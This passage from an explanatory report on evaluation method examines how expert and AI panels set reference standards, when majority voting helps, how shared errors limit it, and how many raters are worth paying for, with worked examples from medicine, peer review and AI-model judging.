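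They strongly recommend against dropping patients on whom the experts disagree, though some researchers do this. Suppose a new test is right for 95% of the 80 patients on whom a panel agrees and for 60% of the 20 on whom it doesn't. Its accuracy across all 100 patients is 88%, but leaving out the 20 disputed ones would raise the measured accuracy to 95%. They also suggest asking experts how sure they are, which researchers did in only about 5% of the studies.

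Another problem arises when the panel sees the result of the test under evaluation. If the experts rely on that result, the test is partly compared with itself and will look too accurate. This is called *incorporation bias*. Withholding the result prevents this, but the experts may then make worse diagnoses. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 18% of studies gave the panel the result, and they generally recommend withholding it. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise in which the panel makes one diagnosis without the result and a second with it, so that readers can see how much the result changed the diagnosis.

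*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, shows how a careful panel can work. Six experts formed two panels of three. They did not see the results of the tests under evaluation, except for one that clinics already routinely use. Both panels diagnosed the same 20 patients, which let the researchers measure how well the panels agreed.

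A panel can also delay its diagnosis. *Symptom checkers*, a paper about apps that suggest diagnoses, recommends following patients for a set period and then asking clinicians for a diagnosis. The reference standard would still be an opinion, but the clinicians would know how the illness had developed.

### Majority vote or discussion?

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), Google researchers and a radiologist compared ways of settling disagreements. They used 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. Two panels of three radiologists judged each X-ray for six findings. The members first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in anonymous written comments. The table shows how well the two panels agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. In the "any reader" column, a finding counts as present if at least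 one of the three radiologists reported it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

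A majority vote agreed with the reference standard better than single readers did on every finding. Discussion added a lot for fractures and fluid but little or nothing for the other findings.

Fractures are easy to overlook, but when one radiologist had spotted a fracture, the others generally accepted it once it was pointed out. Counting a fracture as present if any radiologist reported it worked as well as discussion. With fluid, the radiologists mainly disagreed about how much was enough to report. A clear written definition might prevent some of those disagreements, and Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds in advance.

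The researchers had no CT scans to check the labels against, so these figures measure how repeatable the labels are, not how accurate. Discussion made panels report more of every finding except fluid, and the X-rays alone can't show whether the extra findings were real. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, the two panels discussed the same image and reached opposite conclusions.

### Breast biopsies and a panel of specialists

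A panel's consensus can make ordinary practitioners look inaccurate when the categories are hard to separate. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 American pathologists each read 60 slides from a set of 240 biopsies. Three internationally recognised specialists had read all 240 separately, and all three agreed on 75% of them. They settled the rest by discussion over four full-day meetings.

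The pathologists matched this consensus in 75.3% of their 6,900 diagnoses. The table also shows how often the specialists' own first readings matched the consensus. *Atypia* means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS) is abnormal growth confined to the milk ducts.

| Consensus diagnosis | Pathologists who matched it | Specialists' first readings that matched it |
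| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All slides | 75.3% | 90.3% |

The pathologists disagreed with the specialists' consensus on about half of the atypia cases, but they weren't necessarily wrong. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the specialists' classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. Breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, so any boundary between categories is partly a convention. The comparison also favored the specialists, because they chose the slide they thought best represented each diagnosis and their first readings contributed to the consensus.

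The researchers checked whether the choice of reference standard affected the results. In 17 cases, the specialists had at first disagreed, then agreed on a diagnosis that was not the most common one among the pathologists. Replacing the specialists' consensus with the pathologists' most common answer, or dropping these cases, hardly changed the results. This offers limited reassurance, because the 17 cases are only 7% of the set and could not have moved the overall figure far. The check also can't detect errors that the specialists shared with most of the pathologists, which could be found only by following the patients.

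Software can inherit the same uncertainty. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* used 240 digital breast slides that three pathologists had labelled by consensus. A program that reproduced all of their labels would match these three pathologists' threshold for atypia, which may not be the best one.

### Leaving the rater out

The specialists had a head start because raters who help to set a standard tend to agree with it. The five coin-tossers in the earlier example matched their own majority 69% of the time, and 13 coin-tossers would still match theirs 61% of the time. Each would score the 50% expected from guessing if compared with the majority of the others, with ties broken at random.

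Researchers should therefore exclude each rater's own vote from the majority vote used to score that rater. This matters most when comparing people with software, because the people have an unfair advantage if their votes count towards the standard and the software's don't.

Leaving a rater out of the reference panel doesn't remove errors that the rater shares with colleagues. In *As if sand were stone*, Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020) had 13 radiologists examine 417 knee scans from a Stanford University data set and say whether each showed a torn ligament or a torn meniscus (a pad of cartilage). The radiologists' estimated accuracy averaged 81% when compared with the data set's own labels and 87% when compared with the majority of the other radiologists.

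The six-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals that Cabitza and colleagues report, 80–82% and 86–88%, don't overlap. They call the difference statistically insignificant, with a p-value of 0.68. The usual test gives that p-value if each percentage comes from 13 observations, so they may have counted each radiologist as a single judgment.

Shared mistakes are one likely reason for it. Cabitza and colleagues note that doctors err more often on difficult cases, and they found that a formula assuming independent errors consistently overestimated the accuracy of the radiologists' majority. Errors in the data set's labels could also contribute. By the distortion formula, radiologists who were really 87% accurate would score 81% if about 8% of the labels were wrong and the label errors were unrelated to their own. The comparison therefore shows that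 the two standards differ, but it doesn't establish that the other radiologists' majority is the worse one.

### When individual opinion is the target

Sometimes there is no right answer independent of people's opinions. A website that removes offensive comments may want to know how many of its users would agree with each decision. Resnick and colleagues argue that a majority vote is then the wrong reference standard, and that using a larger panel can make it a worse one.

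Suppose everyone objects to the same third of the comments on a site, and 30% of people object to each of the rest. One filter removes every comment and another removes none. The table shows how often each filter agrees with one randomly chosen person and with the majority vote.

| Yardstick | Filter that removes everything | Filter that removes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 53.3% | 46.7% |
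| Majority of three | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The first filter agrees with more people, but even a panel of three ranks the second one higher. A majority vote discards the 30% in a 70–30 split. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a program against each person separately and averaging the scores. Extra raters still help because they make the average more precise.

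They extend this advice to some tasks that do have a right answer. A hospital may face more blame for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have, and scoring against individual raters gives more weight to the obvious cases. If all mistakes are equally bad, researchers should use the true answers where they can get them. When true answers aren't available, Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score, and that a panel of three can rank two programs wrongly when a single rater would rank them correctly.

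They consider this last situation uncommon, which seems too optimistic for medicine. Kellerhuis and colleagues found hundreds of studies that relied on panels because there was no definitive test, and a missed disease harms the patient no less when it is hard to see.

A score against individual opinions can look low even when it is close to the best possible. If 80% of people give the same answer on each item, no program or panel can agree with a randomly chosen person more than 80% of the time. To make such scores easier to interpret, Resnick and colleagues propose *rater equivalence*, the size of the smallest human panel that would score higher than the program. In this example, one person agrees with another 68% of the time, the majority of three people agrees with a further person 73.8% of the time, and the majority of five does so 76.5% of the time. A program that scores 75% would have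 a rater equivalence of five, because its score is above that of a panel of three and below that of a panel of five.

The comparison is fair only if the human panel combines its votes well. A poor voting rule would lower the panel's score and make the program seem to match a larger panel than it really does.

### Journal standing and the quality of ideas

No test like a biopsy can establish the quality of a research idea, so researchers sometimes use the standing of the journal that published the resulting paper as the reference standard. Gong and colleagues scored journal editors this way. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, the instructions for one AI model define the four tiers by journal rankings. The top tier contains journals on the select UTD24 list and some leading journals from the *Financial Times* list of 50, and the bottom tier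 contains journals rated 2 or 3 in a British guide for business schools.

The model's task is to predict where an idea would be published, so the journal is the correct answer by definition. But the instructions also describe the top tier as "paradigm-shifting" and the bottom as "incremental", which treats prestige as quality. A journal's decision depends on an editor and a few reviewers, and reviewers agree with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. Where a paper is published also depends on where the authors chose to submit it and how well they carried out the work.

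The distortion formula can be adapted to four tiers if wrong answers are evenly spread and the errors are unrelated:

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r) / 3

Suppose, for illustration, that the journal's tier matched the idea's true quality 60% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 60%, and a panel that scored 40% would actually be right about 57% of the time. Guessing would still score 25%, so random errors in the standard can't push an editor with any skill below chance.

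However, editors probably make some of the same errors as journals. Editors who share the tastes of reviewers at top journals will predict publication well even if those tastes are a poor guide to quality. Shared tastes would therefore inflate the editors' scores, while chance in submission and reviewing would lower them. Without another measure of quality, nobody can say which effect is larger.

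### Judging ideas again after the experiments

One way to get a better standard is to carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas from their earlier study of research proposals, 19 written by people and 24 by a language model. They randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The table shows average scores out of ten.

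| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas scored clearly higher before the experiments and lower afterwards, although with so few projects the final difference could be due to chance.

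The drop probably occurred because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some scored it assuming it would. The later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Changes made along the way don't seem to explain the drop. The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, all to experimental details. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving out those six didn't alter the conclusion.

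This looks like bias in the first reviews rather than noise, so asking more people to read the proposals would have narrowed the margin of error on the AI ideas' lead without removing the bias.

The first scores were also a poor guide to which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 19 human ideas runs from about −0.32 to 0.57. Noise in both sets of reviews would also weaken even a strong relationship, so the first scores may be more informative than the correlations suggest.

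The second standard also comes from experts, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the first. Its effectiveness score is the most independent part, because reviewers had to base it on how the method performed against existing ones. Wen and colleagues asked researchers to choose between paired ideas and used test results directly as the standard. This left less room for reviewers' tastes but measured only whether an idea worked, not whether it was new or important.

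## Do panels of AI models gain from voting in the same way?

An organiser can build a panel of AI models by asking one model the same question several times, by asking several different models, or by adding models to a panel of people. As with human raters, a vote helps only when the right answer is the most common one. These three kinds of panel differ in how many errors their members share.

One model's answers to the same question vary mainly because the software picks words partly at random. Voting can remove that variation, which resembles occasion noise in a person, but a gap in what the model has learned will affect every answer. Different models are trained separately, but on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so they should still share some errors. Errors should overlap least between people and models, because they learn in very different ways.

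### Asking one model again

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three language models and Jev, a cheaper system that picks from fixed options, on 93 legal contracts. For each contract, the systems judged whether one statement follows from it, contradicts it or isn't mentioned in it. Each system answered each question 12 times, while the researchers varied the other statements in the request and the number of answers requested.

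| | Jev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements with 12 right answers | 67 | 66 | 64 | 70 |
| Statements with the same wrong answer 12 times | 17 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Statements with varying or invalid answers | 9 | 16 | 21 | 17 |
| Accuracy of one answer on those varying statements | 33% | 56% | 50% | 51% |
| Effect of a three-answer vote on overall accuracy, in points | −1.02 | +0.36 | −0.65 | −0.63 |

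Voting can change a system's result only on statements where its answers vary, and each system's answers varied on 9 to 21 of the 93 statements. On those statements, a single answer from Terra or Sonnet was right about half the time, so a vote was about as likely to overrule a right answer as a wrong one. A single answer from Jev was right only a third of the time, and voting hurt Jev most. All four effects are small enough to be due to chance.

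On 30 other contracts, Zhang and colleagues compared reworded requests with exact repeats. Voting over the answers to three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, while voting over the answers to three reworded requests raised it by 0.19 to 1.11 points. Rewording the request might therefore help slightly more than repeating it, but none of these gains is clearly different from zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to all 12 identical requests for every contract, so voting over those answers could not have changed its accuracy.

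Consistency was also a better sign of accuracy for some models than for others. On the 93 contracts, when Sonnet gave the same answer 12 times, it was right 92% of the time. Jev was consistent more often, but its consistent answers were right 80% of the time.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also did little to improve its accuracy in judging research ideas. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, a later version of Gong and colleagues' study of journal editors, used the same 120 management pitches, divided equally among four tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted each pitch eight times and was right 38.8% of the time. Its most common answer was right for 39.1% of the 115 pitches without a tie.

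### Different models with the same habits

A panel of different models might correct errors that a single model can't correct on its own. In the contract study, Jev was right on 92% of the statements that contradicted the contract but only 60% of those that the contract didn't mention. Sonnet's figures were 66% and 85%. The two systems had different weaknesses, although only 13 of the statements were contradictions. Zhang and colleagues did not test a vote between systems.

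Gong and colleagues tested a panel of four general models from different developers (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5). The panel's most common answer was right on 34 of the 104 pitches where the vote wasn't tied, or 32.7%. By comparison, 11 general models answering alone averaged 31.1%, and guessing would give 25%. The 95% confidence interval for the vote runs from about 24% to 42%, so this panel may have been no better than guessing. It was also less accurate than Gemini alone, though Gemini's score may be inflated because some of its written reasoning partly reproduced the benchmark's content.

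The researchers ran these models on 1 March 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the result is a poor guide to how a panel of current models would score. But it shows that models from different companies can make the same mistake. Six of the 11 put no pitches in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in one tier. If no member of a panel uses the lowest tier, the vote will miss all 30 pitches that belong there, however many models vote.

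The same models did much better when they only had to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-5.2 was right on 78.7% of 300 pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77.3%, where guessing would give 50%. So the models could often tell which pitch was better but drew the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Much of their shared error was a bias towards generous ratings, which voting on tiers does not remove. Ranking the pitches by paired comparisons and then assigning a quarter to each tier would probably have worked better than adding models.

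Shared errors are common well beyond research ideas. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options of a four-option question, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

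This makes it hard to choose a panel, because the most accurate models are also the most likely to be wrong on the same cases.

### When all the models agree

Gong and colleagues also *fine-tuned* four models, which means they trained existing models further, here on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published the paper. Alone, the fine-tuned models were right on 55.0% to 59.2% of the 120 test pitches, averaging 57.5%. The table groups the pitches by how many of the four models gave the most common answer.

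| Models giving the most common answer | Pitches | Right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | 51 | 37 | 72.5% |
| Three | 46 | 27 | 58.7% |
| Two | 23 | 8 | 34.8% |
| All pitches | 120 | 72 | 60.0% |

Over the whole set, voting raised accuracy from 57.5% for the average model to about 60%, depending slightly on how ties are settled. The 72.5% is higher because it covers only the 51 pitches where all four models agreed, and models tend to agree on easier pitches. Voting added nothing on those pitches, since each model alone gave the same answer. On the other 69, the average model was right 46% of the time and the most common answer was right 51% of the time, a gain of about three pitches.

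The journal editors' vote was right 39% of the time across all 120 pitches, so comparing that figure with the 72.5% would exaggerate the models' advantage. The models' comparable figure is 60%, which is still a large lead. Editors also did better when they were unanimous, getting 9 of 13 right.

The level of agreement still helps identify unreliable answers, since accuracy was half as high when no more than two models agreed as when all four did. But all four models gave the same wrong tier on 14 pitches, nearly an eighth of the set. If their errors had been independent and evenly spread, this would have happened about once in 800 pitches. The models learned from the same examples, so they probably picked up the same misleading patterns. Some of the 14 may also be due to errors in the reference standard.

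Averaging the models' probabilities gave similar results to counting votes. The six possible pairs of fine-tuned models scored 59.2% to 60.8%, about 2.4 points above the average single model. The researchers repeated the test in seven other social sciences, comparing a pair with the best single model in each field. The pair won in two fields, tied in one and lost in four. This comparison favors the single model, because the researchers chose it by its score on the same test. Still, the results fit the pattern among doctors, where a vote beat the best member only if the members were similarly accurate.

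### Judging with and without an answer key

Developers increasingly use panels of models to grade other models' work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, then had AI reviewers write reports on the copies. A separate panel of three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority vote whether each report had caught each error.

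The judges had a description of each planted error, so they only had to check whether the report mentioned it. Their yes-or-no verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, and all three agreed 93.5% of the time. On average, each judge was outvoted in about 2% of cases, so one judge would have given nearly the same results as three.

A second panel had the harder job of judging whether general criticisms of the original papers, which had no planted errors, were valid. There was no answer key, and correlations between the judges fell to between 0.32 and 0.58.

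These correlations are between the judges' verdicts, not their errors, so they don't show that voting is useless in the first case or valuable in the second. Judges who are nearly always right will agree closely even if their few errors are unrelated. A vote has more chances to change the outcome when judges disagree a lot, but only an outside check can show whether those changes make the panel more or less accurate.

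Zubeldia and colleagues checked a small sample of the first panel's verdicts. One of them made the same 132 judgments about a single paper without seeing the panel's answers, and agreed with the panel on 127. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the human had not. If the human was right, the judges share a tendency to be slightly too generous, which adding more judges of the same kind would not remove. Nobody made a similar check of the second panel, so we don't know whether its majority was more accurate than one judge.

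The researchers also tested whether judges favoured reports by models from their own company, which would bias a panel drawn from one developer, and found no sign of this. However, the test could not detect a preference that all three judges shared, such as a liking for a certain prose style.

### Reviewers who find different faults

The AI reviewers overlapped only partly in which astrophysics errors they found, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.54. Two of the best were Skepthical, which the researchers built from several developers' models, and Claude Code, a general coding agent that they gave detailed instructions. Skepthical found 46.7% of the planted citation errors and Claude Code found 26.7%, and the correlation between which ones they found was only about 0.04.

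Combining reports from reviewers like these can help a great deal, but not by majority vote. Keeping every citation error that either system reported would find about 60% of the errors, while keeping only those that both reported would find about 13%. Pooling every report also worked well for fractures on chest X-rays.

A combined list also includes every reviewer's false alarms. Only about 3% of these two systems' criticisms of the clean astrophysics papers were clearly false. But across the leading AI reviewers, 30% of criticisms of the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An editor might sensibly accept a single reviewer's report of a miscited paper but ask for a second opinion on an alleged mistake in an equation.

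Combining models from several developers didn't guarantee a better reviewer. Skepthical, which combines models this way, found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 alone found 68.9% and 76.1%, using a prompt of under 500 words that listed the kinds of error to look for. Neither difference was statistically significant, but GPT-5.5 raised a larger share of false alarms.

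### People and models together

The best evidence for mixed panels comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Panels that included both physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, panels of only physicians and panels of only models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors, and physicians often had the correct diagnosis when the models missed it.

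The models in that study are now old, and better ones would deserve more weight relative to doctors. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and doctors are right 70% of the time, all independently. Under the log-odds weights described earlier, it would take four doctors to overrule the model. An equal vote among three doctors and the model, with ties broken at random, would be right only about 86% of the time.

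In Gong and colleagues' study, the editors' vote produced a winner on 89 pitches. It was right on 37 of them, and the best pair of fine-tuned models was right on 56. Both were right on 24, close to the 23 expected if their successes were unrelated. At least one was right on 69, so a mixed panel that always chose correctly between the two answers could in principle reach 77.5%.

Reaching 77.5% would require knowing which side to believe whenever the models and editors disagreed. Only the models were right on 32 pitches and only the editors on 13, so without further information the best choice is always to follow the models, which gives the models' own score of 62.9%. Asking editors only about the 23 pitches that most divided the four fine-tuned models might do a little better. If the editors were right on about 40% of these, as they usually are, they would get about nine right instead of the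 models' eight.

A mixed panel also loses its main advantage if the people see the model's answer first. That may have happened in Gu and colleagues' study of dividing cells, where everyone could see the same AI suggestions. Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses that physicians had made without the models, so the models could not have influenced those diagnoses.

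## How many raters are worth paying for?

An extra rater is worth paying for if the cost is less than the expected gain in accuracy multiplied by how much better off the organiser is with a right answer than with a wrong one. When there are two options and a coin toss settles ties, adding one rater to an odd panel doesn't make the majority vote more accurate, so it makes sense to add raters in pairs.

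Suppose each reading costs $40 and a correct decision is worth $2,000 more than a wrong one. Two more raters cost $80, so they must raise accuracy by at least four percentage points to cover their cost. The table applies this rule to two sets of items on which a single rater is right 80% of the time. On each item in the equal set, 80% of raters are right. In the mixed set, 95% are right on three quarters of the items and 35% on the rest.

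| Panel size | Accuracy, equal set | Value of the last two raters | Accuracy, mixed set | Value of the last two raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | — | 80.0% | — |
| 3 | 89.6% | $192 | 81.5% | $30 |
| 5 | 94.2% | $92 | 80.8% | −$14 |
| 7 | 96.7% | $49 | 80.0% | −$16 |

The organiser should hire five raters for the equal set but only one for the mixed set, although a single rater is equally accurate on both. Gains from adding raters don't always shrink steadily on real items, so comparing value minus cost at every panel size is safer than stopping at the first increase that loses money.

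The best panel size is usually smaller than the size at which accuracy stops rising, because the last few raters added before that point improve accuracy only a little but cost as much as the first. Accuracy stopped rising at about ten junior researchers in Gong and colleagues' study and at about nine raters for mammograms and fingerprints.

If misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, the organiser should value them separately. At the rates Wolf and colleagues measured, five radiologists per mammogram could find as many cancers as one while recalling about 1,100 fewer healthy women in every 10,000 screened. This would take 40,000 extra readings, or about 37 for each recall avoided, so the extra radiologists are worth paying for only if avoiding an unnecessary recall is worth more than the cost of 37 readings.

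A larger panel may also have to include weaker raters. If two raters with 60% accuracy join three with 80%, all of them independent, the accuracy of an equally weighted majority vote falls from 89.6% to 86.9%. Adding the two would raise accuracy only if each were right more than two thirds of the time. *Optimum committee size*, by Karotkin and Paroush, gives criteria and an algorithm for choosing a panel size when competence falls as the panel grows.

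An organiser who pays for every reading can waste a lot on an oversized panel. In the equal set, going from five raters to 21 would cost another $640 and add at most $116 of value. Koriyama and Szentes argue in *A resurrection of the Condorcet jury theorem* that oversized committees waste little, but in their model the members decide for themselves whether to acquire costly information.

### Measuring the curve

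A pilot study can show how accuracy changes with panel size if every rater judges every item. The spinal X-rays in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* meet this condition, because all 13 raters read every image, but the same study's magnetic resonance images don't. With suitable data, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the tie rule before looking at any results.
2. Draw many random panels of each size, never putting the same rater on a panel twice. Thirteen raters can form only 286 panels of three and 1,287 panels of five, so a computer can simply use them all.
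3. Score every panel on the same items and average the results for each size.
4. Calculate the gain from each size to the next, with a confidence interval.

The rule for handling ties can greatly change a panel's measured accuracy. Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate are both right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4% and split on 32%. Their vote is 80% accurate if a coin toss settles ties, 64% if ties count as errors, and 94% on the remaining items if the researchers drop ties. When there are two options, plotting only odd panel sizes avoids ties.

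Comparing panel sizes on the same items gives a much more precise estimate of the gain. Suppose a vote of three is right on 164 of 200 items and a vote of five is right on 170, with ten items that only the larger panel gets right and four that only the smaller one does. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 6.6. If each panel had judged a different 200 items, the interval would run from about −4.3 to 10.3. Even the narrower interval is too wide to show whether two more raters are worth $80, because in the example above it corresponds to anything from a loss of $13 to a gain of $133. Narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 2,650 items.

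The spread between random panels is no substitute for this interval, because it narrows artificially as the panels share more members. One remedy is to leave out each rater in turn and recalculate the gain. A method called the *jackknife* turns these changes into a standard error:

standard error = √((R − 1) / R × sum of squared deviations from the average gain)

Here R is the number of raters. The organiser also needs a standard error for the choice of items, and can estimate it by redrawing the items at random, with repeats, and recalculating the gain each time. Squaring the two standard errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a slightly cautious estimate of the total uncertainty.

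If an analysis ignores that the same people rate many items, it can make a panel that is too small look large enough. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another.

An organiser who wants to score a method rather than decide each item must also choose between more raters per item and more items. For *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), researchers paid online workers $0.004 per rating to test explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. At most budgets, expected error was lowest with two raters per image, or with one when another AI model supplied a starting estimate. Their budget of about $0.70 per explanation would buy 175 ratings, enough for two people to rate each of 87 images.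 By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that a comparison of two AI models on a fixed budget can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings for each.

### Calling a third rater only when two disagree

If two raters agree on a yes-or-no item, a third can't change the majority. An organiser can therefore start with two raters, call a third only when those two disagree, and get the same decisions as a full panel of three. The average number of readings per item is 2 plus the rate of disagreement.

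Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate disagree on 32% of items. If a third rater reads only those items, the average is 2.32 readings per item instead of 3. The first two raters are both right on 64% of items, and the third picks the right side on 80% of the disputed 32%, which adds 25.6%. The total accuracy is 89.6%, the same as a majority vote with three raters on every item. At $40 per reading, the cost falls from $120 to $92.80 per item.

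The same idea works for larger panels. Stopping as soon as three raters agree gives the same 94.2% accuracy as a panel of five but takes an average of 3.63 readings. With early stopping, moving from a panel of five to one of seven in the equal set would cost about $52 per item instead of $80, only slightly more than the $49 it is worth. The drawback is delay, since later raters can't start until the earlier ones have finished.

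It may be worth paying more for a better third rater. If the third rater were right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise to 94.4%, slightly above that of five ordinary raters. But disputed items tend to be hard, so even an excellent rater may do worse than usual on them. A third rater also can't correct the 4% of items on which the first two make the same mistake.

Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, proposed a "2+1" rule of this kind for drug trials in ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. The trial doctor films the patient's bowel and scores the inflammation from 0 to 3, and an off-site reader then scores the video. A second off-site reader scores it only if the first two scores differ. The idea came from a NASA operating system for computers in space, which can leave a third processor idle unless the first two disagree.

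Gottlieb and Hussain found in unpublished data that pairs of experts gave different scores about 40% of the time. They expected to need a third reader in 30–50% of cases, which would add 30–50% to the cost and bring a relative improvement in accuracy of 7–11%. The cost estimate makes sense if the trial has already paid for the site doctor's score, so that the third reader's cost is compared with that of one off-site reading. Compared with two paid readings, the increase would be only 15–25%.

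They also slightly understate the relative improvement by dividing the gain by the panel's accuracy instead of the single reader's. A rise from 80% to 89.6% is an improvement of 12%, not 10.7%. A bigger weakness is that they calculated these figures with Condorcet's formula, which assumes independent errors, instead of measuring accuracy. Both researchers worked for Quintiles, a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers.

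In *The 2 + 1 paradigm*, Ahmad, Gottlieb and Hussain (2015) explain that under this rule the third reader doesn't see the earlier scores or know that anyone disagreed, so the third score is an independent vote rather than a ruling on the other two. If all three scores differ, the trial uses the median.

Data from a later trial support the estimate of how often a third reader is needed. Reinisch, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Alternative Endoscopy Reading Paradigms Determine Score Reliability and Effect Size*, found that the site doctor and the first off-site reader gave different scores to 36% of the videos filmed after 12 weeks of treatment. But by the site doctors' scores, 31.5% of patients had improved, compared with 18.3% by the off-site readers' scores. If the site doctors were biased, the 2+1 rule would give a biased reader one of the first two votes on every patient.

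When two off-site readers disagreed in the study by Reinisch and colleagues, they and a third reader agreed on a score in a video call, so the study did not test the 2+1 rule itself. At week 12, the two sets of off-site scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.78 with each other, and each had one of about 0.94 with the final scores. The correlation with the final scores is higher partly because the two readers' score became the final score whenever they agreed.

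### Recommended panel sizes

Most recommended panel sizes aim to make scores repeatable, so that a different panel would give similar ones. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reliability of an average gives the number of raters needed:

n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

Here r is one rater's reliability and R is the target. The answer depends heavily on the task, as four studies show.

In *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999) asked 24 physicians whether chest X-ray reports showed that patients had certain conditions. A single physician's reliability averaged 0.80. They concluded that one physician of confirmed reliability could provide a good enough reference standard for measuring a computer program's overall performance, but that judging the program case by case would take six physicians, to reach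 a reliability of 0.95. The Spearman-Brown formula gives five at the average reliability, but the hardest condition, at 0.67, would need ten.

Marking brain recordings is much harder. In *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band*, six reviewers had a reliability of only 0.59, and it would have taken 17 to reach 0.8. That is too many for one epilepsy centre to use routinely, so the paper suggests that several centres build a shared set of marked recordings.

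Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH grant proposals, with about 26 reviewers per proposal (*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*). They estimated that the overall score has a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and would need 12 to reach 0.5, which they consider a reasonable minimum. Scores for a proposal's significance would need 17 to 21 reviewers.

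| Task | One rater's reliability | Raters for 0.5 | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading X-ray reports | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| NIH applications of every quality | 0.34 | 2 | 8 | 37 |
| Marking brain recordings | 0.19 | 5 | 17 | 80 |
| NIH proposals that all eventually won funding | 0.08 | 12 | 48 | 228 |

The second row uses the estimate by Erosheva and colleagues. Their warning about narrow ranges of quality applies to the last row, because the NIH eventually funded all the proposals that Forscher and colleagues studied, although half were early versions it had turned down. A funder may therefore need only a few reviewers to separate strong applications from weak ones, but many more to rank the strong ones.

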